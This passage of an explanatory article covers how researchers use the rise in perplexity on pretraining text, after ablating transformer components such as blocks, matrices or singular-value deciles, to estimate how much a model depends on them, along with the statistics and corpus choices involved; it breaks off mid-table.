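# Perplexity change on pretraining text as a measure of how important parts of a language model's weights are

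## Weight components, ablation and perplexity

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. To measure how much a trained model depends on some part of its weights, researchers commonly remove that part, run the model on ordinary text such as novels or encyclopedia articles, and record how much worse its predictions become. They usually report the change as a rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. People use this number to decide which parts to discard when compressing a model and which to examine when studying how it works.

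The change in perplexity after removing a component is evidence of how much the component matters, but not of what it does, which is often what people really want to know. Perplexity could rise sharply whether the component copies names from earlier in the text, keeps track of grammar, or merely holds the numbers inside the model in a usable range.

### Next-token prediction and training

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The cat sat on the", a decent model gives "mat" and "floor" a fair share of the probability and "of" almost none. A text of a thousand tokens therefore tests about a thousand predictions. Running these tests takes little compute.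 As Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, a single pass through the model produces a prediction at every position, each based only on the tokens before it.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model repeats this exercise over an enormous body of general text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the process by which models learn to predict the next word. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) stress that a model that gets good at the exercise also learns a good deal about language and the world. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and narrower set of examples. For instance, in *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow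 (2024) fine-tuned BERT, an older Google model, on a collection of yes/no questions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a measurement made before it may not hold afterwards.

### Blocks and matrices

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer has a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. A stack of blocks, which share a layout but have separate weights, updates these vectors in turn, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last block's output. Meta's LLaMA-7B has 6.7 billion weights and 32 blocks. *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cut it to 4.5 billion weights by deleting 11 blocks, so each block has about 200 million weights.

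Each block contains an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In the notation of Staats and colleagues, most of the block's computation uses six matrices.

Attention uses four of them. The query matrix W_Q, the key matrix W_K and the value matrix W_V multiply the vector at each position and so produce a query, a key and a value for it. To update a position, the model multiplies its query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, divides each product by the square root of the key's length, and applies a softmax. The results are weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values under these weights:

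Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so the model cannot use the token it is predicting. Several attention heads do this calculation in parallel, each with its own slice of the query, key and value matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, and LLaMA-7B has 32. The attention-output matrix W_O then combines the heads' results into one vector of the model's hidden width.

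In the feed-forward part, the up-projection matrix W_U expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number, and the down-projection matrix W_D returns the vector to its original size. Vaswani and colleagues expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and used a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the LLaMA models, this part also has a gate projection, the layer's seventh matrix, whose output is multiplied entry by entry with that of the up-projection.

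Each of the two parts adds its output to the incoming vector rather than overwriting it. This arrangement, known as a residual connection, is why removal experiments work. If researchers delete a whole block, the next block receives the vectors without the deleted block's addition. The model still runs, though its predictions may get slightly or much worse.

A weight component is any part of the weights that an experimenter can remove as a unit. Components range in size from a block to a single weight, with attention heads, matrices and groups of singular directions in between.

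### Ablation, loss and perplexity

An ablation removes or neutralises a component in a trained model, without retraining, to measure how much the model currently relies on it. If training resumed after the removal, the remaining weights would adapt and make up for part of the damage, so the experiment would instead measure how replaceable the component is.

To put a number on the change, take a text of N tokens and note the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

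L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

With natural logarithms, the unit is nats per token. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and each halving of one token's probability adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the sum in the brackets once the minus sign has done its work. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

PPL = exp(L)

Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the lowest possible value is 1. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, it can be read, unlike the loss itself, as a number of equally likely tokens. A model would have a perplexity of 20 if, at every step, it spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens that included the right one.

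Here is the calculation for a text of four tokens, before and after an ablation that halves the probabilities of the first and the third:

| Token | Probability, intact model | −ln p | Probability after ablation | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2.079 | 0.0625 | 2.773 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.386 | | 1.733 |
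| Perplexity | | 4.00 | | 5.66 |

The perplexity increase is the perplexity after an ablation minus the intact model's perplexity on the same text, here 5.66 − 4 = 1.66. Staats and colleagues report this difference. Kim and colleagues remove one block at a time from the full model and rank the blocks by the perplexity after each removal. This gives the same ranking as the perplexity increase, because the intact model's perplexity is the same for every block. Kim and colleagues also point out that the score is practical because it requires only forward passes, which means running the model without computing how the loss responds to each weight.

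A perplexity increase is an estimate of functional importance, which is how much a model's behaviour on a stated measure and stated data depends on a component. The term means little unless both the measure and the data are given. Functional importance is also different from the component's function, which is what it actually contributes to the computation. The four tokens illustrate the difference. Suppose that a different ablation halves the probability of the first token, from 0.5 to 0.25, and doubles that of the third, from 0.125 to 0.25. All four tokens now have a probability of 0.25, so the perplexity is 4 and the increase is zero, even though the component had raised the probability of the first token and lowered that of the third. Or suppose that the two halvings in the table had affected tokens 2 and 4 instead. The increase would again be 1.66, but the component would be one that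 helps with different words.

### Singular values

A whole matrix is a coarse thing to remove, and a single weight is usually too fine. A tool from linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, supplies units of intermediate size. It allows one to write any matrix W as a product of three:

W = USVᵀ

U and V are orthogonal matrices, which turn or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. The raised T means that rows and columns swap places. S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal, in decreasing order, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by W therefore turns or reflects the input, stretches it along each axis by a separate factor, called a singular value, and turns or reflects it again. *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition* (Austin, 2009) is a good informal introduction that describes the singular values as the amount of stretching in different directions.

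TU Delft's *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through the matrix with rows (5, 2) and (0, 6). Its singular values are 3√5 ≈ 6.71 and 2√5 ≈ 4.47. An input that points along (1, 2) comes out 6.71 times as long, pointing along (3, 4). An input at right angles to it, along (−2, 1), comes out 4.47 times as long, pointing along (−4, 3). Each singular value has its own simple matrix, and W is their sum:

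```
[ 5  2 ]     [ 1.8  3.6 ]     [  3.2  −1.6 ]
[ 0  6 ]  =  [ 2.4  4.8 ]  +  [ −2.4   1.2 ]
```

To remove the smaller singular value, we set it to zero in S and multiply the three matrices together again. This leaves only the matrix with 1.8 in its corner. Inputs along (1, 2) give the same output as before, while inputs along (−2, 1) now give zero. W keeps its size, but all four of its entries change, so this is very different from deleting individual weights.

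The matrices in a language model have hundreds or thousands of singular values, and experimenters tend to remove them in groups. Staats and colleagues rank the singular values of each matrix and divide them into deciles, with the largest values in the first and the smallest in the tenth. A query matrix in BERT has 768 singular values, so each decile holds about 77.

The last deciles may matter to the model, although in much of data analysis they would be worthless. Austin, for example, takes a noisy scan of a small black-and-white image, finds three large singular values (14.15, 4.67 and 3.00) followed by a drop to 0.21, and gets a cleaner picture by discarding everything after the third. But a singular value measures only how strongly a matrix amplifies a direction, and later blocks may depend heavily on a direction that this matrix amplifies very little. Finding out whether they do requires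 removing the direction and measuring how much worse the model performs.

### Task accuracy

The main alternative to perplexity as a measure of that damage is task accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the model's answer is usually taken from its probabilities rather than from text it writes. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the widely used Language Model Evaluation Harness, describe the standard procedure. The evaluator appends each candidate answer to the question in turn, runs the model, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy are therefore both computed from next-token probabilities, but they use different tokens and combine the probabilities differently.

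A model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions can depend heavily on how they are presented and scored. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, distinguish two formats. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options, and the evaluator scores only the letters A, B, C and D. On the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 56.7% for Mixtral-8x7B in a cloze format and 81.3% in a lettered one. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, did better in the cloze format, scoring 38.0% compared with 26.6% in the lettered one, which is barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Each model's weights were the same in both formats, so anyone comparing accuracy before and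 after an ablation needs to keep the format fixed.

Every further token lowers an answer's total log-probability, which favours short answers. If the correct answer has three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, and a wrong answer has one token with a probability of 0.1, the products are 0.064 and 0.1, and the wrong answer wins. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens changes the comparison to 0.4 against 0.1, and the correct answer wins. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, the developers of GPT-3 divided by the number of tokens, while the evaluations of the Llama models divided by the number of characters. The Evaluation Harness generally reports accuracy both with and without a correction for length. A less common adjustment subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question, so that a phrase gets no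 credit for being common. Two studies that report "accuracy" on the same benchmark may have scored the answers differently, which is worth checking before comparing their numbers.

Each question scores 0 or 1, whatever its format. Qian and colleagues note that during training, the probability of the correct answer can rise steadily, but accuracy doesn't improve until that answer overtakes the others. They therefore also test continuous scores, such as the probability of the correct answer. Ablation can likewise lower this probability without changing accuracy. For example, if it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while the closest rival's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the question still counts as answered correctly.

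## Why prediction loss on general text became the yardstick

Well before large language models existed, researchers removed parts of neural networks to see how much the error grew. Two papers from around 1990 developed this method on networks with no more than about ten thousand weights. They defined a component's importance essentially as people do now and ran into some of the method's difficulties.

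### Relevance and saliency

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to find out which units of a trained network it could do without. (A unit computes one number from a weighted sum of its inputs.) They defined the relevance ρ of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it:

ρ = E(without) − E(with)

If E is the perplexity and the unit is a weight component, this difference is the increase in perplexity. Mozer and Smolensky thought measuring it directly would take too much computation, because a network with n units needs n separate passes through the training examples, so they estimated it. Their method multiplies each unit's output by a coefficient, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is removed. The slope of the error at 1 gives an estimate of the error at 0, and one can calculate the slopes for all units together without changing any coefficient.

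Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the same definition to single weights. They called the change in the training objective after deleting a weight its saliency, and they too replaced the direct measurement with an estimate, though a more careful one. It starts from a Taylor series, which predicts the loss at a nearby point from its slopes and curvatures here. If each weight wᵢ changes by Δwᵢ, the loss changes by

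ΔL = Σ gᵢΔwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢΔwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼΔwᵢΔwⱼ + higher-order terms

where the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, hᵢᵢ is the curvature (how fast that slope changes as the weight moves), and hᵢⱼ measures how far the effect of changing one weight depends on another. The full table of these second derivatives, the Hessian, had about 6.5 million entries for a network of only 2,600 weights. So Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions:

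- Training has converged to a minimum of the loss, where all the slopes are zero. The first sum disappears.
- The effects of deleting several weights simply add up. The third sum disappears.
- The loss is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

Deleting a weight means changing it by −w, and what remains for each weight is

saliency = h·w² / 2

The formula predicted the damage well until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 weights, roughly 30% of the network. After that, the actual error rose above the prediction. They explain that the interactions between pairs of weights, which the formula ignores, matter more as deletions accumulate, and that the higher-order terms grow as they delete larger weights.

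A toy example shows how much interactions between pairs of weights can matter. Take a model with two weights, both equal to 1, and the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is currently zero. Both curvatures are 1, so each weight has a saliency of 0.5, which is exactly how much the loss rises if either is deleted alone. Deleting both raises the loss by 2, because deleting the second weight after the first adds another 1.5. Even tiny networks can behave like this. *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1993) introduced a method that keeps the whole Hessian, and on a network that had learned XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), only this method deleted the correct weights every time.

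A transformer block has about 200 million weights, so removing one is a large change. Kim and colleagues scored the blocks of LLaMA-7B with an estimate of this family, keeping the slope term and dropping the curvature, and used the scores to remove 20% of the model. After light retraining, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 3,631.7. When they instead chose the blocks by removing each one and measuring perplexity, it was 17.7. Most of the difference came from the early blocks, whose importance the estimate understated. When they manually exempted the first four and last two blocks from removal, perplexity with the estimate fell to 20.2.

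Direct measurement is now practical for large components. LLaMA-7B has 32 blocks, so measuring all of them takes 32 runs over a small sample of text. The importance of each of its 6.7 billion weights still has to be estimated.

### The case for loss on general text

The definition of relevance does not specify which error to measure or on what data. For language models, the natural candidate is prediction loss on general text, because pretraining adjusted the weights to reduce that loss.

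*Optimal Brain Damage* assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the slopes are zero and no curvature is negative, so any small change to the weights either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. There is no such guarantee for benchmark accuracy, which may well rise when a model loses a component. Even for the loss, the guarantee is only approximate in practice, because developers tend to stop training before the minimum, the test text differs from the training text, and removals are not small. The argument is also weaker for chat models, because their developers have since trained the weights for a different objective.

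General text also needs no labels or prompts, since the next token is always the right answer. This avoids the answer-format problems that affect multiple-choice accuracy. Using general text also reduces the risk of tuning a measurement to one benchmark. *ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) compresses models by discarding singular values, and uses calibration text from pretraining data "to avoid overfitting to a specific task".

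Prediction loss also allows different parts of a model to be compared on a common scale. Yuan and colleagues tried nine degrees of truncation on every matrix they wanted to compress and recorded the perplexity each time. They could then decide how much to cut from a query matrix in one block and how much from an up-projection in another. Measures taken inside the model are harder to compare. A common one scores a block by how similar its output is to its input, but Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *BlockPruner*, object that this ignores the block's effect on the model's final output. A block could make a small change that later blocks depend on. The loss is computed from the final output, so it includes the effect of that change on later blocks.

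### Statistical precision

Prediction loss gives a graded result for every token, and even a short book has tens of thousands of tokens. This is probably its biggest practical advantage over accuracy, though it is easy to overstate.

Here is an illustrative comparison, with round numbers. Suppose that a model answers 73.6% of about 3,270 questions correctly on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to the particular questions drawn, is

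√(0.736 × 0.264 / 3,270) ≈ 0.0077

or about 0.8 percentage points. Now suppose that we run the intact and the ablated model on the same 100,000 tokens and subtract their losses token by token. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and if the tokens are independent, the standard error of the average difference is

0.5 / √100,000 ≈ 0.0016 nats

If an ablation raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which is a 1% rise in perplexity, the increase would be more than six standard errors above zero.

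Much of this precision comes from subtracting losses on the same tokens, because some tokens are nearly certain and others, such as an unfamiliar surname, are very hard for any model to predict. If individual losses had a standard deviation of 3 nats, two separate samples of 100,000 tokens would give a difference with a standard error of 0.013 nats, more than eight times as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models' accuracy question by question too. If an ablation changes whether the model is right on 5% of the questions, in roughly equal numbers in both directions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.4 points, half the figure above. The ablation would still need to cause a net loss of about 26 correct answers before the drop was two standard errors from zero.

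Points and nats are different units, of course, and precision is useful only if the quantity moves when the model gets worse. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked at both halves of this. They defined a benchmark's signal as the spread of scores between models and its noise as the variation between the last checkpoints of one training run, both relative to the average score. For models with a billion weights, accuracy on the harder ARC questions wandered over a range of 1.7 points during the final 30 checkpoints. Switching from accuracy to perplexity improved the ratio of signal to noise and made small experiments a better guide to large ones. They compared separately trained models on benchmark tasks rather than ablated models on novels, so this supports graded scores in general more than it supports any particular text. (Staats and colleagues, too, moved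 from accuracy to perplexity in their experiments on singular values.)

The figure of 0.0016 nats is too low, however, because tokens are not independent. A component that helps with dialogue matters throughout a chapter of dialogue, and one that carries names forward matters each time a name returns. *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth* (2026) points out that treating the tokens of one passage as separate observations understates the uncertainty.

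When each document has m tokens whose loss differences have a correlation of r, the variance of the average difference is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent tokens. If the 100,000 tokens came from 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a correlation of just 0.01 would multiply the variance by 11 and the standard error by 3.3, to 0.0052 nats. The 0.01-nat increase in loss from the ablation would then be less than two standard errors from zero, instead of six. Longer extracts from the same few books help little, so it is better to use more documents.

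One does not need to know r to correct for it. The remedy is to resample whole documents, a form of the procedure that statisticians call the bootstrap. *GatedV* (2026) gives a recipe that carries over directly to ablations:

1. For each document, add up the loss differences between the two models and count the tokens.
2. Draw documents at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some will appear twice and some not at all.
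3. Divide the total loss difference of the drawn documents by their total number of tokens.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Both models must get the same drawn documents in each round so that, as *Objective vs. Search* (2026) explains, the difficulty common to both models cancels out. Exponentiating the interval's endpoints gives an interval for the ratio of the two perplexities. With ten or twenty documents, the interval will be wide and rather unreliable. Even with many documents, it covers only the random variation from sampling texts of that kind.

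### Weight size and activation variance

Some quantities are quicker to compute than the effects of ablations. The simplest is the size of the weights, but it can be a misleading measure of importance. Mozer and Smolensky listed reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may hardly matter: the weights' effects can cancel, the receiving units may already be near their maximum output, or the unit may produce nearly the same number all the time, in which case a constant could replace it. In one of their experiments, a network had four inputs and needed only the first. It still learned an average connection strength of 0.83 for the third input, whose correlation with the answer was 0.2, compared with 3.15 for the first. The relevance of the first input was 5.36, and that of the third was 0.06.

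By the saliency formula, a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, ten times that of a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1. Ranking weights by size amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same for every weight. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* warns that small weights can be necessary for low error. Le Cun and colleagues found that deleting the least salient weights first did considerably less damage than deleting the smallest first. Size was still a useful guide, because deleting weights at random did so much more damage than either method that its curve would not fit on the same graph.

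Weight size was a very poor guide to which whole blocks to remove. When Kim and colleagues removed the blocks of LLaMA-7B with the smallest weights, again 20% of the model, perplexity after retraining was 7,720.7. Measuring perplexity may favor blocks chosen by perplexity, but average accuracy on seven benchmarks was also far lower, at 34.4% compared with 61.9% when perplexity was used to choose the blocks.

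A subtler substitute is the variance of the activations, the vectors that pass from block to block. These vectors vary a lot from token to token along some directions and little along others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in order of variance, and it is tempting to conclude that the model does its work in the first few. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights whose activations have 768 dimensions. He kept only the highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity:

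| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Discarding a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. On the larger Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 directions of highest variance halfway through the model with the 128 that best predicted the final block's output, and found a 4% overlap. That is close to chance, since two random sets of 128 directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, if overlap means the share of one set's span that lies within the other's.

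His explanation is less convincing than the table. He writes importance as variance times sensitivity, where sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts to a small change along a direction. This is reasonable and resembles the saliency formula. But he also reports that sensitivity was roughly uniform across all 768 dimensions. If so, importance would be proportional to variance, and keeping 95% of the variance should have kept most of what matters.

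*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports that, at the last layer of GPT-2, nudges along the eight directions of highest variance changed the output probabilities by 0.12 nats on average (in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Equally large nudges along random directions changed them by 0.56 nats, and nudges along the eight most influential directions by 6.0 nats. At least at that layer, the output's sensitivity varies greatly between directions and is low along those with the highest variance.

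Salfati's paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, fraQtl AI Research. It covers two models and one source of text, and most of its evaluations use 16 samples. A jump from 47 to 3,441 is far too large to be explained by the small sample, but the claim that variance is a poor guide in transformers in general needs more support. Quemy, also a sole author, tested six models and found more mixed results. In Pythia-70m, the variance was spread over many directions, and 32 directions chosen by variance preserved perplexity about as well as 32 chosen for their effect on the output (276 and 285). In the Qwen models, the variance collapsed onto one direction midway through but not at the end. Variance is sometimes a fair proxy, but one has to measure the loss to find out when. Both papers use perplexity to evaluate their results, so they show that variance cannot stand in for perplexity,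 but not whether perplexity is the right thing to care about.

### The average as a choice of task

One can object that general text is not neutral, because an average over it is a task like any other, one that weights each kind of prediction by how often it occurs. Suppose that removing a component raises the loss by 3 nats on one token in 10,000, say in chemical formulas, and has no effect elsewhere. The average loss rises by 0.0003 nats, which is too small to detect in the example above. A component whose removal adds 0.01 nats to every token would score 33 times higher, although a chemist would surely need the first one more.

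Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network on a task with a rule and an exception. The network had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounted for 15 of the 16 possible cases, and its relevance was 1.49, compared with 0.17 for the exception unit. They considered this ranking correct because they wanted a simpler network that followed the rule, but it would have been no use to someone who cared about the exception.

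Real text has a similar divide. Quemy compressed GPT-2's final activations to fewer and fewer coordinates and recorded how many each token needed to keep its loss within 0.5 nats of the original. For 34% of tokens, 8 coordinates were enough, while 39% needed more than 128, so an average over the two groups describes few of the tokens. Rare words were much more likely to be in the group that needed more than 128.

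The objection is sound, but it applies to every alternative too. Accuracy on BoolQ, for example, is an average over yes/no questions that somebody chose to collect. General text at least comes close to the mix of text the model was trained on. Experimenters can also split the saved token losses by document or word frequency, or look at chemical formulas separately, without rerunning the original or the altered model.

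If a model has one known use, though, average loss on general text may be the wrong objective. Le Cun and colleagues cut an entire layer out of a network that recognised handwritten digits. The mean squared error, which they had trained it to minimise, rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on new data, but the network misclassified a smaller share of the new digits.

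## Choosing the text and computing perplexity on it

Anyone who runs an ablation has to choose a corpus (a collection of text) and decide how to feed it to the model. Papers often don't report all of these choices. For example, Staats and colleagues measured perplexity on BookCorpus but didn't state the number of tokens or the length of the passages in their paper, although their code is public.

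### BookCorpus and the alternatives

BookCorpus comes from *Aligning Books and Movies* (Zhu, Kiros and colleagues, 2015), which matched film scenes with passages in the books the films were based on. To train a model of sentence similarity, Zhu and colleagues downloaded 11,038 free books by unpublished authors, each with more than 20,000 words. Together the books have 74 million sentences and 985 million words.

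Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, later examined the files and found only 7,185 different books. Of these, 2,930 occur more than once, and six occur five times. By their counts, a file drawn at random has a 61% chance of having at least one duplicate. Another 98 files were empty, and up to 655 seemed truncated. Romance made up 26% of the files, fantasy 14% and vampire stories 5%, with hardly any nonfiction. The writers had not consented to this use, and many of the books carry notices that forbid redistribution.

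The creators no longer distribute BookCorpus, so "BookCorpus" in a recent paper can refer to any of several versions. One version is two large files with one sentence per line and no markers between books. Another, BookCorpusOpen, is a replacement from 2020 with 17,868 books from Smashwords, the same website the original used.

The usual alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Corpus | Contents | Main drawback for ablations |
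|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Self-published fiction | Many duplicates, no official test set |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles | Only 60 articles in the test set |
| C4 | Filtered English web pages | Very little source code |
| The Pile | 22 sources, including web pages, papers, code, court opinions and books | The average depends on how the sources are mixed |

The Pile suits this purpose because it comes with a large sample of text that a known family of models has mostly not seen, which few other corpora offer. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) set aside validation and test sets of more than 1 GiB each and removed from the training data anything that also appeared verbatim in those sets, though they warn that some duplicates may remain.

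### Text that the model has already seen

Google trained BERT on BookCorpus, and the research group EleutherAI probably trained its Pythia models on much of the same text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained one set of models on the Pile and another on a deduplicated copy. The Pile includes BookCorpusOpen under the name BookCorpus2, with a weight of 0.75%. Staats and colleagues used a 410-million-weight model from the deduplicated set. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 207 billion, so it went through all of the text once and nearly half of it twice.

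The overlap with the original BookCorpus is probably incomplete. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the original books with current listings and found that 406 now cost money. A later collection of free books may well lack those. For Llama 3, there is no way to check because Meta has not fully disclosed the training data.

"Pretraining text" can mean passages from the training set, unseen passages from the same sources, or other text of a similar kind. The choice matters because a model can memorise training passages, especially ones that occur many times. Removing a component that helps to reproduce those passages raises the loss on them, even if the component doesn't help to predict new text.

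Copyright notices are a good example. Bandy and Vincent found one sentence, which tells readers who haven't bought the book to go and buy a copy, 788 times in BookCorpus. Suppose that an extract of 2,048 tokens from the front of a book includes a 40-token notice, and that the intact model gives each of the notice's tokens a probability of 0.99. If an ablation lowers these probabilities to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the loss on the extract rises by

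40 × ln(0.99 / 0.1) / 2,048 ≈ 0.045 nats

which is a 4.6% rise in perplexity. Such notices are a tiny part of whole novels, but they are common on the first pages, so experimenters who take the opening of every book will get far too many of them. Extracts from random positions largely avoid this.

It is unclear how often memorised text changes a ranking of components. Pythia is well suited to testing this because Biderman and colleagues published the order of the training data and a tool that reconstructs every batch. One could run the same ablations on passages the model has seen and on held-out passages from the same source. Choosing passages from early in training would not avoid the problem, because Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's place in the training order did not affect how likely the model was to memorise it.

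Text seen in training is the right choice for finding where a model stores what it has memorised. Held-out text is better for the more common question of how much a component helps the model predict new text.

### Windows, start tokens and sample size

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at a time (1,024 for GPT-2 and 2,048 for Pythia), so the experimenter has to cut a novel into windows. Gao and colleagues cut each document into windows that did not overlap and scored every token once. This keeps computation low, but tokens near the start of a window have little context. On average, a token in a 2,048-token window has about 1,000 others before it. Gao and colleagues found that the loss was lower at later positions, where the model had more context.

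Overlapping windows give tokens more context. The stride is the number of tokens the window moves each time, and after the first window, one scores only the new tokens. With a window of 2,048 and a stride of 512, each newly scored token has at least 1,536 tokens before it. This takes about four times as much computation, because a text of 100,000 tokens needs 193 windows instead of 49.

For ablations, the length of the window also limits which components can appear important. If an attention head mainly retrieves names from 1,500 tokens back, removing it will barely change perplexity in windows of 512 tokens. In the edition of BookCorpus with one sentence per line, sentences have 13 words on average, so a script that treats each line as a document measures prediction with almost no context. Joining consecutive lines solves this, but one still has to find where each book ends.

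Researchers commonly join all documents into one long text before cutting it into windows. Some windows then contain the end of one document and the start of another, so the model predicts the second with irrelevant text in front of it. Gao and colleagues avoided this by evaluating each document separately.

The first token of a window has nothing before it, so one can either leave it unscored or put a special start token in front, as some tokenizers do automatically. This choice can also affect predictions for later tokens, because the attention heads in many models place a large share of their attention on the first position, whatever token is there. It is safest to follow the format used in the model's training.

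Compression studies often use 128 extracts of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in all. That sample size became standard because more text did little to improve the pruned models, and it may be too small for comparing the effects of two ablations. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the token-level differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and a correlation of 0.01 within each document. If every extract comes from a different document, the standard error is about 0.0045 nats, so an increase of 0.01 nats is only just distinguishable from zero. Using 512 extracts of 512 tokens would reduce the standard error to 0.0024 nats with the same number of tokens, but the model would have less context.

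### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Perplexity is an average per token, and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose models A and B both assign a one-million-byte text a total negative log-probability of 729,000 nats. They predict the text equally well, but A's tokenizer produces 243,000 tokens and B's produces 300,000. A's loss is then 3.00 nats per token and B's is 2.43, so their perplexities are 20.1 and 11.4.

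If an ablation adds 7,290 nats to each total, A's perplexity rises by 0.61 and B's by 0.28, though the damage is the same.

Gao and colleagues recommend bits per byte (BPB) instead. If the text has L_T tokens and L_B bytes, and the loss per token is ℓ nats, then

BPB = (L_T / L_B) × ℓ / ln 2

Both models score 1.052 before the ablation and 1.062 after it. The number of bytes depends only on the text (in the standard UTF-8 encoding), not on the tokenizer. For a given model and text, the conversion multiplies every loss by the same constant, so the ranking of components stays the same.

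The tokenizer can still affect a ranking when the corpus is mixed. With GPT-2's tokenizer, Gao and colleagues counted 0.243 tokens per byte in BookCorpus2 and 0.441 in GitHub code. In a test set with equal numbers of bytes from each, code would supply 64% of the tokens and so 64% of the weight in the average loss. Researchers can weight the sources equally by calculating the loss for each one and averaging the results.

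### Masked models

BERT has no perplexity in the ordinary sense, because perplexity requires predicting each token from only the preceding text, and BERT learned to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The usual substitute is pseudo-perplexity. To compute it, one hides each token in turn, records the probability the model gives that token based on all the others, and puts these probabilities into the perplexity formula.

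However, the product of these probabilities is not the probability of the text. In the phrase "San Francisco", for example, the model may give each word a probability of 0.9 when the other is visible. The product is 0.81, although the sentence was never 81% likely to mention that city. A left-to-right model might give "San" a probability of 0.001 and then "Francisco" 0.9, for a product of 0.0009. Pseudo-perplexities can be compared with each other if the model and the text are the same, but not with the perplexity of a left-to-right model like Pythia. Rare words cause a further problem because the tokenizer may split them into fragments, and the model can often predict a hidden fragment from the visible ones.

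It is also slow, because a passage of 512 tokens takes 512 passes through the model instead of one. Sixty ablations on 100,000 tokens would take six million passes. A faster option is to hide a random 15% of the tokens at once and use the same hidden positions for every ablation. This is close to how BERT was trained. Staats and colleagues reported perplexity only for Pythia and judged BERT by its accuracy after fine-tuning.

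### Calibration text

Many studies calculate importance scores on calibration text, remove the components with the lowest scores, and then measure the damage on test text. If both texts are the same, the damage will look too small. Some components score low only by chance on that particular sample, and removing the lowest-scoring components tends to pick them. Methods that also adjust the remaining weights can add to the problem by fitting those weights to the calibration text.

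Even a different sample from the same corpus can flatter a method. *GRASPrune* (2026) tests a pruning method on LLaMA-2-7B and varies only the text for a scaling step. Penn Treebank, in this table, is an older corpus of mostly newspaper text:

| Text for the scaling step | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, C4 | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
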